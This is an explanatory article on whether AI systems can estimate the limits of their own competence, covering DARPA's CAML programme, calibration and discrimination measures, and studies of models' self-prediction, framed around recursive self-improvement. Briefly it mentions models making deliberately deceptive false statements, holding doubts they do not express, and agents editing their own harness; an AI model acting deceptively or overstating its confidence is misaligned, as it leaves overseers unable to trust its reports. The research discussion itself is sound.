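# Whether current AI systems can model the limits of their own competence, and why that matters for self-improvement

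## What is claimed when AI systems are said not to know their own limits?

Critics often say that current AI systems do not know their own limits. Competence is the probability that a system succeeds at a given task under stated conditions, and the criticism concerns its scope, which is the range of tasks and conditions over which the system is competent, including where that range ends. A system that knew its limits would have some estimate of that range and could use it, for example to decline a job or ask for help. Some critics also argue that a machine that cannot tell where its abilities end cannot take over the work of improving its own design. That conclusion can be false even if the criticism is true, because a system that misjudges itself may still improve if something outside it measures the results.

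### Language models and agents

The dispute is mainly about language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar products. A language model is a neural network, which uses a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights to predict what comes next in a text. The rules for these predictions come from training rather than from programmers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that a training algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, and that this process produces the model's internal features.

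Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. This produces a "base model" with a broad range of information. In post-training, developers prepare the base model for use by training it further on selected examples, rewarding answers that people prefer and, for mathematics and code, rewarding correct answers. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer.

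Pretraining text contains a great deal about people and older AI systems, but it cannot contain a record of how well the finished model performs, because that model does not exist when developers collect the text. Post-training could supply this information, since the model attempts tasks and receives a score. Whether the model develops a usable estimate of its own success depends on what the developers reward.

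An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a file or a web page, chooses an action such as running a piece of code, takes in the result and continues until it meets a stopping condition. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses "harness" for everything around the model that makes this possible, including its instructions, tools and memory. An agent can edit its own harness. In a claim about self-knowledge, "the system" may therefore mean the bare model or the model with its harness. The claim can be true of one and false of the other, because an agent with a file of its past failures has information about itself that the model's weights may lack.

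### Self-improvement and recursive self-improvement

Self-improvement is a lasting change that a system makes to itself or its successor and that raises its performance. In recursive self-improvement, each improved version must also be better at making the next improvement.

In the sceptical essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) compares three systems. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, using a fixed learning procedure that people had designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent, repeatedly modifies its own software and tests the changes on programming benchmarks. These changes can make it better at later modifications. AlphaEvolve searches for better algorithms, including some that help train its underlying language model. Klainerman grants that such systems can improve parts of themselves, but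 he finds nothing in them close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

Whether any of this already counts as recursive depends on the definition. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, adopt a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. On this scale, recursive self-improvement is weak when a system gets better within a fixed algorithmic framework, and strong when its ability to improve also gets better. They place virtually all present systems at the weak level. Chen and colleagues classify systems by how changes are judged to be improvements. "Bounded self-refinement" relies on a fixed outside evaluator, such as a test suite, while open-ended recursive self-improvement also alters the criteria or machinery of improvement. By that test, the Darwin Gödel Machine still depends on an outside evaluator, however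 good it becomes at rewriting itself, because people chose its benchmarks.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive self-improvement can run through a research organisation of AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers, and does not require a single program that edits its own code, provided that the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. AI companies often mean something stronger. Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* uses the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, which the company says it has not achieved.

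### The two-step claim

Critics argue that current AI systems cannot automate their own design because they lack a model of the scope of their own competence. They assume, often without saying so, that a system needs such a model to find its weaknesses, choose what to work on and judge whether a change has helped.

Amiri Golilarz, Penchala and Rahimi (2025) argue in *Bridging the Gap* that today's AI systems cannot examine the boundaries of their own competence and do not separate the domains they can handle from those for which they are "structurally unprepared". They claim that systems unable to model their own ignorance cannot make real progress toward autonomous, self-directed learning. They base this argument on the architecture of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which runs along fixed computational pathways, whereas the human brain has circuits that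 monitor confidence. The paper reports no experiment, and this difference does not show that transformers cannot monitor confidence, since a network might learn to do so in another way.

Klainerman writes that people who become aware of a specific intellectual limitation can take steps to overcome it, an ability that critics say machines lack. He too expects humans to keep making the major improvements in AI that need new ideas, but his main reason is that optimisation toward a given objective does not produce new conceptual frameworks. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position: Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, also hold that sustained self-improvement needs self-assessment, but they think many of the ingredients already exist.

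Official bodies have tended to make claims about self-knowledge more cautiously. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed experts about the barriers to developing AI that could automate most cognitive labour. Its *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025) reports that models often appear confidently wrong, which suggests that they lack "a high degree" of awareness of the extent of their own knowledge. AISI cautions that training may reward confident claims and that some false statements may be deliberate deception. A model can therefore make a confident error while holding a usable signal of doubt that it does not express.

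### DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme

The claim that AI systems do not know their own limits predates today's language models. In January 2019 the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched a programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML). DARPA acknowledges on the programme's web page that learning systems can perform well in settings similar to those they learned in, but says they could not communicate their task strategies, how completely they had been trained for a given task, what factors may influence their actions, or how likely they were to succeed under specific conditions.

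A system that fails to communicate its limits may or may not know them. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), the launch announcement, claimed that AI systems have both a "lack of awareness of their own competence" and an inability to convey it. In it, the programme manager, Jiangying Zhou, gave the example of a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car reports that in such weather it tells people from objects with 90% accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99% accuracy from fewer than 100 attempts. The rider needs to know both the accuracy and the number of attempts, because a short record makes the estimate less certain and covers fewer kinds of rain.

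DARPA's call for proposals, *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, sought systems that would remember the conditions they had encountered, summarise their own behaviour in rules such as "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly", and use both to produce statements of competence that people could understand. Military & Aerospace Electronics (2019) reported a plan for three years of research and one of demonstrations. Four companies won contracts worth about $21 million in total. The U.S. Department of Defense's project summary, *CAML* (2023), published in March of that year, repeated the 2019 diagnosis almost word for word. This shows that the official view had lasted, but it adds no new evidence for that view. The programme is now complete.

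*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes a working example built by BAE Systems, one of the contractors. An image-recognition network estimated the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car. The team generated 80,000 images in rain, snow, dusk, night and other conditions and trained the network on half of them. A separate statistical model learned which conditions affected the network's performance, and further models used those conditions to predict how well the network would do. The combined system could warn that darkness might spoil the estimate of the distance to an embankment. It scored 80% on a measure of how often its performance estimates fell within the expected band when it could use only a few combinations of conditions, and 99% when it could use them all.

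So a machine can report on its own competence using fairly ordinary statistics. But the example was made much easier because people picked a single task and varied the weather in a simulator, and a monitor separate from the network assessed its competence. A language model, by contrast, is given tasks that nobody listed in advance.

### Four things a system might know about itself

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) defines an autonomous system's competencies as the skills and behaviours that an evaluator expects if the system is to carry out tasks to a desired standard. Competence is thus relative to a standard, and a system's perceived competence may differ from its actual competence. "Knowing one's limits" can still mean several things. A new employee at a translation agency who must decide which jobs to accept, for example, would need four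 kinds of knowledge.

When a client asks a translator for the German term for a clause in a lease, she needs to be able to tell whether she knows it so that she doesn't bluff. The counterpart for a language model is being able to tell whether it knows the answer to a single factual or mathematical question.

Predicting whether she will complete a task is harder. She may know nearly every term in a forty-page contract and still miss Friday's deadline, because she works slowly, translates the same phrase in two ways or finds an unreadable scan on page thirty. She has to account for many steps and for her ability to notice and fix mistakes. So does an agent that accepts the job of repairing a large program. Israelsen and colleagues distinguish assessments made before, during and after a task. Only an assessment made beforehand helps her decide whether to take the job.

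The agency may also ask which kinds of work she can do, so that it knows what to send her. She might answer that she can handle leases and contracts, that she needs a reviewer for patents, and that she should not be sent medical leaflets. To answer, she has to judge how well she would handle documents she has not seen, and know what changes her limits, such as a short deadline. DARPA was asking for this kind of knowledge when it called for systems that know their learned abilities and the conditions under which they learned them.

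The last question is why she fails there. Suppose her medical translations come back full of errors. A course will help if she lacks the vocabulary, but if she skims long documents, she needs shorter jobs or a second reading instead. She can know that her medical work goes badly without knowing why. For a system that is to redesign itself, knowing why it fails is more useful than knowing where, because the cause shows what to fix.

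A system does not need to be conscious to model its own limits. A self-model here is information inside a system that represents the system's own properties and that the system can use to predict its behaviour or results. Zhang and colleagues likewise define introspection by function, as a system's capacity to simulate and evaluate its own operations. The BAE monitor, for example, forecast a network's errors from the weather, which does not require feeling doubt.

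### Three readings of the claim about self-knowledge

Critics who say that AI systems do not know their limits may mean that the systems have no self-model at all. Amiri Golilarz and colleagues take this view, writing that modern networks do not internally signal uncertainty and cannot distinguish reliable outputs from unreliable ones. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) offers some support. One language model gave three incompatible descriptions of itself, depending on how the researchers framed the request. When it wrote diary entries as itself, they mostly described a human day, and only 1 of 25 used AI vocabulary. The paper argues that a system with a self-model should know which descriptions are its own and should correct an inconsistency when it sees the evidence. However, this evidence concerns identity more than ability, and a model could write a human diary and still predict its mistakes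 in algebra. The claim that a system has no self-model would be refuted by a signal, either inside the model or in its stated confidence, that separates its correct answers from its wrong ones better than chance and that the system can use, for example to decline a question.

On a milder reading, AI systems do have a self-model, but it describes AI systems in general. If the agency asked the translator what she finds difficult, she would name what new translators usually find difficult. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this by asking models to predict their own behaviour and then asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general". The general answers predicted each model's behaviour about as well as its answers about itself, and they concluded that models have "a theory of AI behavior, not a self-model". To refute this reading, a model's predictions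 about itself would have to match its behaviour better than its predictions about AI in general do, and better than other models' predictions about themselves do. They would also have to match its own behaviour better than they match other models' behaviour.

A test for self-specific knowledge can detect it only if models differ in what they are good at. On a test of ability across academic subjects, Blandfort and Pawar estimated that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the individual model, so a model's failure to show self-specific knowledge there is weak evidence that it lacks such knowledge. Lacking it also does little harm when all models struggle with the same subjects, because each can predict its own performance well from general knowledge about AI systems. Those predictions would be less accurate for a system that kept changing itself and so became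 less like the systems that the general knowledge describes.

The remaining reading is that models have useful confidence signals on single questions but cannot reliably use them to work out where their competence ends. A translator could similarly hesitate over the right words and still accept jobs beyond their ability. AISI's cautious wording is consistent with this reading, since a system can lack a high degree of awareness and still have some. A model produces such a signal only after it is given a question, but to know its limits it would also have to judge tasks that nobody has set yet. One could try to estimate those limits by having a model generate many sample questions in a field and averaging its confidence over them. Anyone defending this reading must then argue that such averages are wrong, most likely where tasks differ from those in training. A system would refute this reading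 if it specified in advance the kinds of task and the conditions under which it becomes less successful, and later trials confirmed its predictions on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

The argument about self-design supports different conclusions depending on which reading is used. A system with no self-model could learn about its weaknesses only from outside tests. One that lacked only a map of its abilities could still catch many of its failures as they happened and work on those, but it would struggle to find weaknesses in abilities that nobody had thought to test.

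## How can one tell whether a system knows its limits?

The usual test is to ask a system how likely it is to succeed at each of many tasks, have it try them, and compare its estimates with the results. One task is not enough, because a system that correctly gives itself a 70% chance will still fail about three times in ten. Several of the measures used for this comparison come from weather forecasters, who faced the same difficulty long before AI researchers did.

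### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Write $P$ for the stated probability, and let $Y$ be 1 if a task succeeds and 0 if it fails. Calibration means that, for every probability $p$ the forecaster uses,

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid P = p) = p.$$

Of the tasks given 70%, in other words, 70% succeed. The most common measure of how far a system falls short of this is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the $N$ estimates into $M$ bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. For each bin $B_m$ they take the average stated probability, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$, and the fraction of tasks that succeeded, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$. The ECE is the average gap between the two, with larger bins counting for more:

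$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

An ECE of 0.38 means the bins are off by 38 percentage points on average. However, averaging within a bin can hide errors. If a system estimates a 52% chance of success on each of ten tasks that all fail, and 58% on each of ten that all succeed, the 50–60% bin has an average estimate of 55% and a success rate of 50%, so it shows an error of only 5 points.

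Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the tasks that will succeed than to those that will fail. Its usual measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Pick one success and one failure at random, and call their stated probabilities $P_s$ and $P_f$. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(P_s > P_f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(P_s = P_f).$$

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) uses difficulty ratings to calculate it, as the chance that a model rates a question it gets wrong as harder than one it gets right. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so a system could halve all its probabilities without changing its score.

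### The Brier score

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is sensitive to both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the result $y_i$:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The score also rewards honest probabilities. Suppose a system's best estimate of its chance is $q$, but it states $p$. By its own lights, it should expect a score of

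$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The system cannot change the second term by choosing what to state, and the first is zero only when $p = q$. Stating any other value worsens the expected score, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) notes, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. Some plausible rules lack it. If the penalty were the absolute difference between $p$ and the result, a system with an estimate of 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so it would do better to exaggerate. Under the Brier score, it expects 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty. A proper rule cannot correct the estimate itself, though, because a system that wrongly estimates 73% still expects its best score from stating 73%.

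To see what a score is made of, group the tasks by stated probability. Let group $k$ contain $n_k$ tasks with stated probability $p_k$, of which a fraction $o_k$ succeed, and let $o$ be the overall success rate. Then

$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k - o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{o(1-o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

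Reliability is a squared calibration error, so despite its name a smaller value is better. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates spread around the overall rate, and it is zero if the forecaster puts all the tasks in one group. Uncertainty depends only on how often the system succeeds. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) derives the formula in two steps. Within a group, the average squared error is $(p_k - o_k)^2$ plus the variance of the results, $o_k(1-o_k)$. By the law of total variance, the average of those variances equals the overall variance $o(1-o)$ minus the variance between groups, which is the resolution. Other strictly proper scores split in the same way, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the result to forecasts with more than two possible outcomes.

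The uncertainty term makes it risky to compare Brier scores between systems. A system that succeeds at 95% of its tasks and always gives 95% as its confidence scores 0.0475, which looks excellent, but its estimates don't indicate which tasks it will fail. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, objects to both the ECE and the Brier score because they mix a model's knowledge with how well its confidence tracks that knowledge. One remedy is to compare each system's Brier score with its own uncertainty term. Estimates beat a constant forecast of the overall success rate only if their resolution exceeds their reliability term.

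*Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes another remedy, which comes from psychology. Psychologists use d′ to measure how well someone can tell two alternatives apart, such as a faint tone and silence. Meta-d′ measures, on the same scale, how well the person's confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones. If the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1, the person's confidence reflects all the evidence behind the decisions. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends meta-d′ for AI systems whenever possible. It is often not possible, because the method needs a choice between two alternatives and most questions put to language models are open-ended. Cacioli used the ratio in an earlier version of his paper but dropped it after realising that forcing open-ended questions into the method kept the ratio near 1 whatever the model did.

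### Three forecasters

Suppose a system can do 35 of 100 tasks, and three forecasters estimate its chance of success at each. Forecaster A says 35% every time, and B says 73% every time. C says 70% for 40 of the tasks and about 12% for the other 60. The system can do 28 of the first group and 7 of the second. It gains 1 point for each success and loses 1 for each failure, so it attempts only tasks rated above 50%, where the expected gain is positive.

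| | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.144 | 0 | 0.372 | −30 |
| C | about 0 | 0.81 | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.146 | 16 |

The uncertainty term is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275 for all three. A's score equals this term, B's is worse by the square of its 38-point error, and C's is better by its resolution. C's AUROC is computed over the 35 × 65 = 2,275 pairs of one success and one failure. C rates the success higher in 1,484 pairs and the two equally in 707, which count half, so the AUROC is 1,837.5 / 2,275, or about 0.81.

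A is perfectly calibrated but has no information about any particular task. Its 35% could have come from a record of past results, and it avoids losses only by declining every task, including the 35 that the system can do. B attempts every task, gaining 35 and losing 65. C attempts 40 tasks, gaining 28 and losing 12. Calibration alone is therefore not self-knowledge, because a forecaster can be calibrated without distinguishing between tasks.

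Discrimination is not enough either. If C gave confidences of 95% and 60% for the same two groups, its AUROC would still be 0.81, but it would attempt every task and lose 30, as B does. This fault is easier to fix than A's, because anyone with a record of the results could map 95% to 70% and 60% to 12%. The same correction applied to B would only turn it into A.

B's numbers come from *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, solved 35% of 100 programming tasks but gave its finished work an average 73% chance of being correct. Rescaling these estimates to fit the results lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, but it could not improve the AUROC of 0.58 because it kept the estimates in the same order.

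Recalibration can do harm. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a method for image classifiers that other researchers had recommended for its low calibration error. The method replaces each probability with the observed frequency for its bin. On a test with 100 kinds of image, it cut the average calibration error by more than 90%, but the Brier score more than doubled and accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. The new probabilities were better calibrated but much less informative. The researchers who recommended the method had not checked accuracy or any proper score.

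### What knowledge of scope would require

Forecaster C is better than the other two, but a good score on 100 tasks does not show that a system knows the limits of its competence. To show this, its estimates would have to come before the attempt, show both calibration and discrimination, stay accurate under new conditions, change after failure, affect what the system does, and be more accurate than an outside predictor's.

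Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that most research on models' confidence asks for an estimate once the model has an answer to inspect. Even the "knowledge boundary" part of *AwarenessBench* (2026) has a model answer a question first and then judge, in a separate turn, whether it was able to answer correctly.

Models that reason before they reply can solve a short problem in their reasoning and report how it went, which makes it hard to get estimates of success made in advance. Barkan and colleagues switched reasoning off for short tasks to prevent this. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could solve various problems and searched the reasoning for mathematical notation, numbered steps and other signs of a solution. On mathematics, reasoning models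 were often working through the problem. This is a sensible way to judge whether one can solve a short problem, but it doesn't help with a task that takes a week.

The same two measures apply to a system's knowledge of which kinds of task it can do. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested 33 models that take images as well as text. They described one kind of task at a time, such as counting objects or reading text, showed two examples and asked how many of 100 new questions the model would get right. GPT-6.1 Terra, an OpenAI model, predicted 86% on average and achieved 87%. But it expected to do worst at finding details in high-resolution images, which was one of its best tasks, at 94%. Its predictions, like forecaster A's, were accurate on average but a poor guide to where it would fail.

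Estimates that are accurate on familiar tasks can also fail on unfamiliar ones. Forecaster A is calibrated only while the mix of tasks stays the same. If the system can do 10 of the next 100 tasks, A's estimate of 35% is 25 points too high. Researchers usually test confidence on held-out questions from the same benchmark, which cannot reveal this problem. Even conformal prediction, a method that guarantees an error rate for a model's outputs, normally assumes that new cases resemble the old ones.

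Kim and Moon blurred, compressed or shrank images, covered parts of them, added noise, or showed more objects to count. All 27 open models (those with public weights) underestimated how much their accuracy would fall when there were more objects to count, and 22 predicted almost the same accuracy with 21–50 objects as with 1–3. For blurred or partly covered images, most predicted too large a drop, so no single correction for optimism would fix both errors.

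A system should also revise its estimates of its own success after a failure, most of all for tasks like the one it failed. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models nine contracts, each for one programming task. A model could accept or decline each contract, earned $1 for a success and lost $1 for a failure, and could see how its earlier contracts had gone. Kim and Moon instead gave models a record of earlier answers to questions of the same kind. With 15 answers marked right or wrong, the average error in the open models' predicted accuracy fell from 22 points to 12. Using the success rate in the record as the prediction does slightly better, so the models showed no special insight into their mistakes. Without the marks, the error fell only to 19 points, so most of the benefit came from someone else's grading. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models, unlike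 humans, struggled to adjust their confidence after seeing how they had performed.

An estimate is of little use if the system ignores it. The contracts also test whether a model acts on its estimates. They pay the same as in the three-forecaster example, so a model should decline any task it gives less than a 50% chance of success, unless it is risk-seeking. Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so bad decisions came mainly from bad estimates. Profit alone is a poor measure of self-knowledge, because some models earned more with experience mostly by accepting fewer contracts, while their ability to tell feasible tasks from infeasible ones barely improved.

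Kim and Moon tested whether the predictions would help a model decide which questions to hand to a stronger system. They handed over the kinds of questions with the lowest predicted accuracy first. On a scale where random order scores 0 and the ideal order scores 1, the open models' predictions scored 0.02. Kim and Moon made these decisions on the models' behalf, so the test doesn't show whether a model would act on its predictions.

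### Passing by recognising hard questions

The remaining requirement, an advantage over an outside predictor, is the easiest to overlook. If the 40 tasks to which forecaster C gave 70% were short and the other 60 long, and every system does worse on long tasks, C could have reached its Brier score of 0.146 by looking at length alone, without knowing anything about the system. One can test for this by adding a second system that also completes 28 of the short tasks and 7 of the long ones, though not the same ones, and looking only at tasks that exactly one of the two completes. Among these, each system completes half of the short tasks and half of the long ones, so length no longer helps to predict which system succeeds, and C's AUROC drops to 0.5.

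Questions in real tests contain many clues to whether a model will answer them correctly. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) separates information about the question from information about the model. If a model is good at science and bad at history, a predictor can score well by recognising history questions, even if it cannot tell which historical facts the model knows. A yes-or-no format is another clue, since a guess is right half the time. Predictors that rely on such clues tend to fail when the questions change.

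Seo and colleagues also criticise SelfAware, a dataset that tests whether models can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. It labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable, however much the model knows about mountains. A model can therefore pass the test through reading comprehension, without any knowledge of itself. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) warns that lowering confidence on difficult-looking questions can also make a model more reliable without reflecting any self-knowledge.

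The obvious control is to have an outsider make the same predictions, or to ask about AI systems in general, as Blandfort and Pawar did. Moran and Whiting define "individuated metacognition" as a model's ability to assess itself on particular questions, without attempting them, beyond what a signal shared by all models explains. They tested whether a model's own repeated yes-or-no judgements predicted its success better than the average judgement of all the models did. The average was better in six of seven comparisons and nearly tied in the other. The models' shared judgements of difficulty matched their shared results mainly on questions that nearly every model got right or nearly every model got wrong. On general-knowledge questions, the correlation between the two fell from 0.59 to 0.23 when those questions were removed. Any sensible predictor can therefore get a good AUROC on a benchmark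 that mixes trivial and impossible questions.

The outside judge must be comparable to the system being tested. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B judged the correctness of Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama3-70B itself did, and attributes this to Qwen's greater subject knowledge. A better-informed judge may therefore outperform a system that has some self-knowledge. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) requires a model to outperform another model that sees the same prompt and text.

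Agreement between models can also hide self-knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a model would answer correctly from its internal activity as it read the question. They trained other probes to make the same prediction from a different model's activity on the same question. Over full test sets, using the model's own activity gave no consistent advantage. But the two models were right or wrong together on roughly 75–80% of questions, so a probe could usually predict one model's result by detecting whether the other would answer correctly. On questions that only one model got right, using the model's own activity gave a small but consistent advantage for factual questions and none for mathematics.

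Other models' results are currently a much better guide to which work a model should hand over than the model's own predictions. In Kim and Moon's test, using other models' average accuracy to pick the harder of two kinds of task was right in 94% of cases, weighted by the size of the gap, compared with 52% for the open models' own predictions. Other models' average accuracy also scored 0.84 on the handing-over scale.

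### What common tests cover

| Test | Before the attempt | Calibration and discrimination | New conditions | Updating after failure | Effect on decisions | Outside predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in a finished answer, scored by ECE and AUROC | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Yes-or-no judgements (Moran and Whiting) | yes | discrimination only | no | no | no | yes |
| Probes (Ashuach and colleagues) | yes | discrimination only | no | no | no | yes |
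| Work contracts (Barkan and colleagues) | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Kinds of visual task (Kim and Moon) | yes | yes | yes | yes | in part | yes |

Kim and Moon come closest to testing everything, but they used single questions about images, and a model that passed might still be unable to predict where a week of programming would go wrong. Long tasks are also expensive to run in large numbers, so measurements on them are imprecise. On Kaddour and colleagues' 100 programming tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex had an in-advance AUROC of 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.75. The low end of that interval is equivalent to guessing, and the high end is close to forecaster C's discrimination.

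## Can language models tell which questions they can answer?

In July 2022, researchers at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) that language models carry usable information about which questions they can answer. They tested models with up to 52 billion weights, nearly all of them base models. They began with multiple-choice questions and took the probability a model gave to each letter as its confidence in that option. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of these questions. Calibration got much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which the models tended to avoid even when it was correct. With that option, a model has to judge whether each of the others is true instead of only comparing them.

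### P(True) and P(IK)

The researchers then measured two kinds of confidence in open-ended answers. One, P(True), is the probability a model gives to a particular answer being correct, judged after the answer has been written. To obtain it, they had the model answer a question, showed it that answer and asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) was the probability the model put on "(A)".

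With no solved examples to follow, the models' estimates of whether their answers were right clustered near 50% and were poorly calibrated. With twenty examples, the estimates became reasonably well calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Showing the model several of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped. For example, a model that has named Thomas Jefferson twice and three other men once each as the third US president has some reason to doubt "James Monroe". Showing several attempts helped less with long answers such as computer programs. Models of every size were better at judging the answers of smaller models than those of larger ones, probably because a capable model's mistakes are more plausible.

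P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it has proposed any answer. The network did not already produce this number, so the researchers added an extra output and trained it to do so. They had the model answer many trivia questions 30 times each. If 20 of the answers to a question were right, they trained the extra output to predict two-thirds for that question. They then tested this predictor on other kinds of question and compared it with one trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming. Neither predictor's training included the school mathematics problems.

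| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four kinds | Brier score, trained on four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Short Python programs | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

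Discrimination transferred to new subjects better than calibration. The predictor trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, perhaps because sums with bigger numbers look harder, but most of its estimates on new subjects were too low. On story completion it gave low estimates to almost everything, and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always estimating 50%. Wider training improved the ranking of the school mathematics problems but changed the predictor from underconfident to overconfident on them. Its Brier score on these problems was 0.121, but a low score was easier to get there because the model answered most of them wrong.

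P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model had a P(IK) of 18%. Placing an encyclopedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%. Hints for mathematics problems also raised P(IK), though misleading hints raised it less than good ones, and hints for a different problem lowered it.

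Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) reflected the particular model or just the difficulty of the question by comparing two models of the same design trained on different text. They looked at trivia questions that only one of the two could answer. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions it got right and 41% on those only model B got right. Model B's averages were 48% on its own questions and 41% on model A's. The models therefore had some self-specific knowledge, but it changed their estimates by only about six percentage points. Ashuach and colleagues later found a small advantage of this kind in newer models, also on factual questions.

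### Three sources of confidence

Researchers can estimate a language model's confidence by reading the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, asking it the same question many times and counting how often its answers agree, or asking it to state its confidence as a number. These methods can give widely different estimates for the same question.

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, the words or pieces of words from which it builds its text, rather than to facts. Suppose a model always identifies George Washington as the first US president, but begins its answer with "George" half the time and "Washington" the other half. Neither wording gets more than 50%, even though both give the same answer. Lettered options avoid this problem because each answer has only one wording.

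Post-training also distorts token probabilities. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards preferred answers. Kadavath and colleagues saw the same in a model that they had trained to be helpful and harmless, and they largely repaired it with a single correction. They replaced each probability $p_i$ with

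$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}},$$

where $T$, the "temperature", was 2.5. With two options, this turns 95% into 76%. The same value of $T$ worked on three different tests, which suggests that training had exaggerated the model's probabilities without destroying the information in them.

Asking a model the same question several times and grouping the answers by meaning avoids the problem of wording. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Each answer looked confident on its own, but the disagreement between them showed that the model was guessing.

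However, output consistency only measures how stable an answer is, and a model can be consistently wrong. Asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 always replied two or three, when the answer is one. A model can also be right without being consistent. Asked to name any number between 1 and 100 that is a product of smaller whole numbers, it may give a different correct answer every time.

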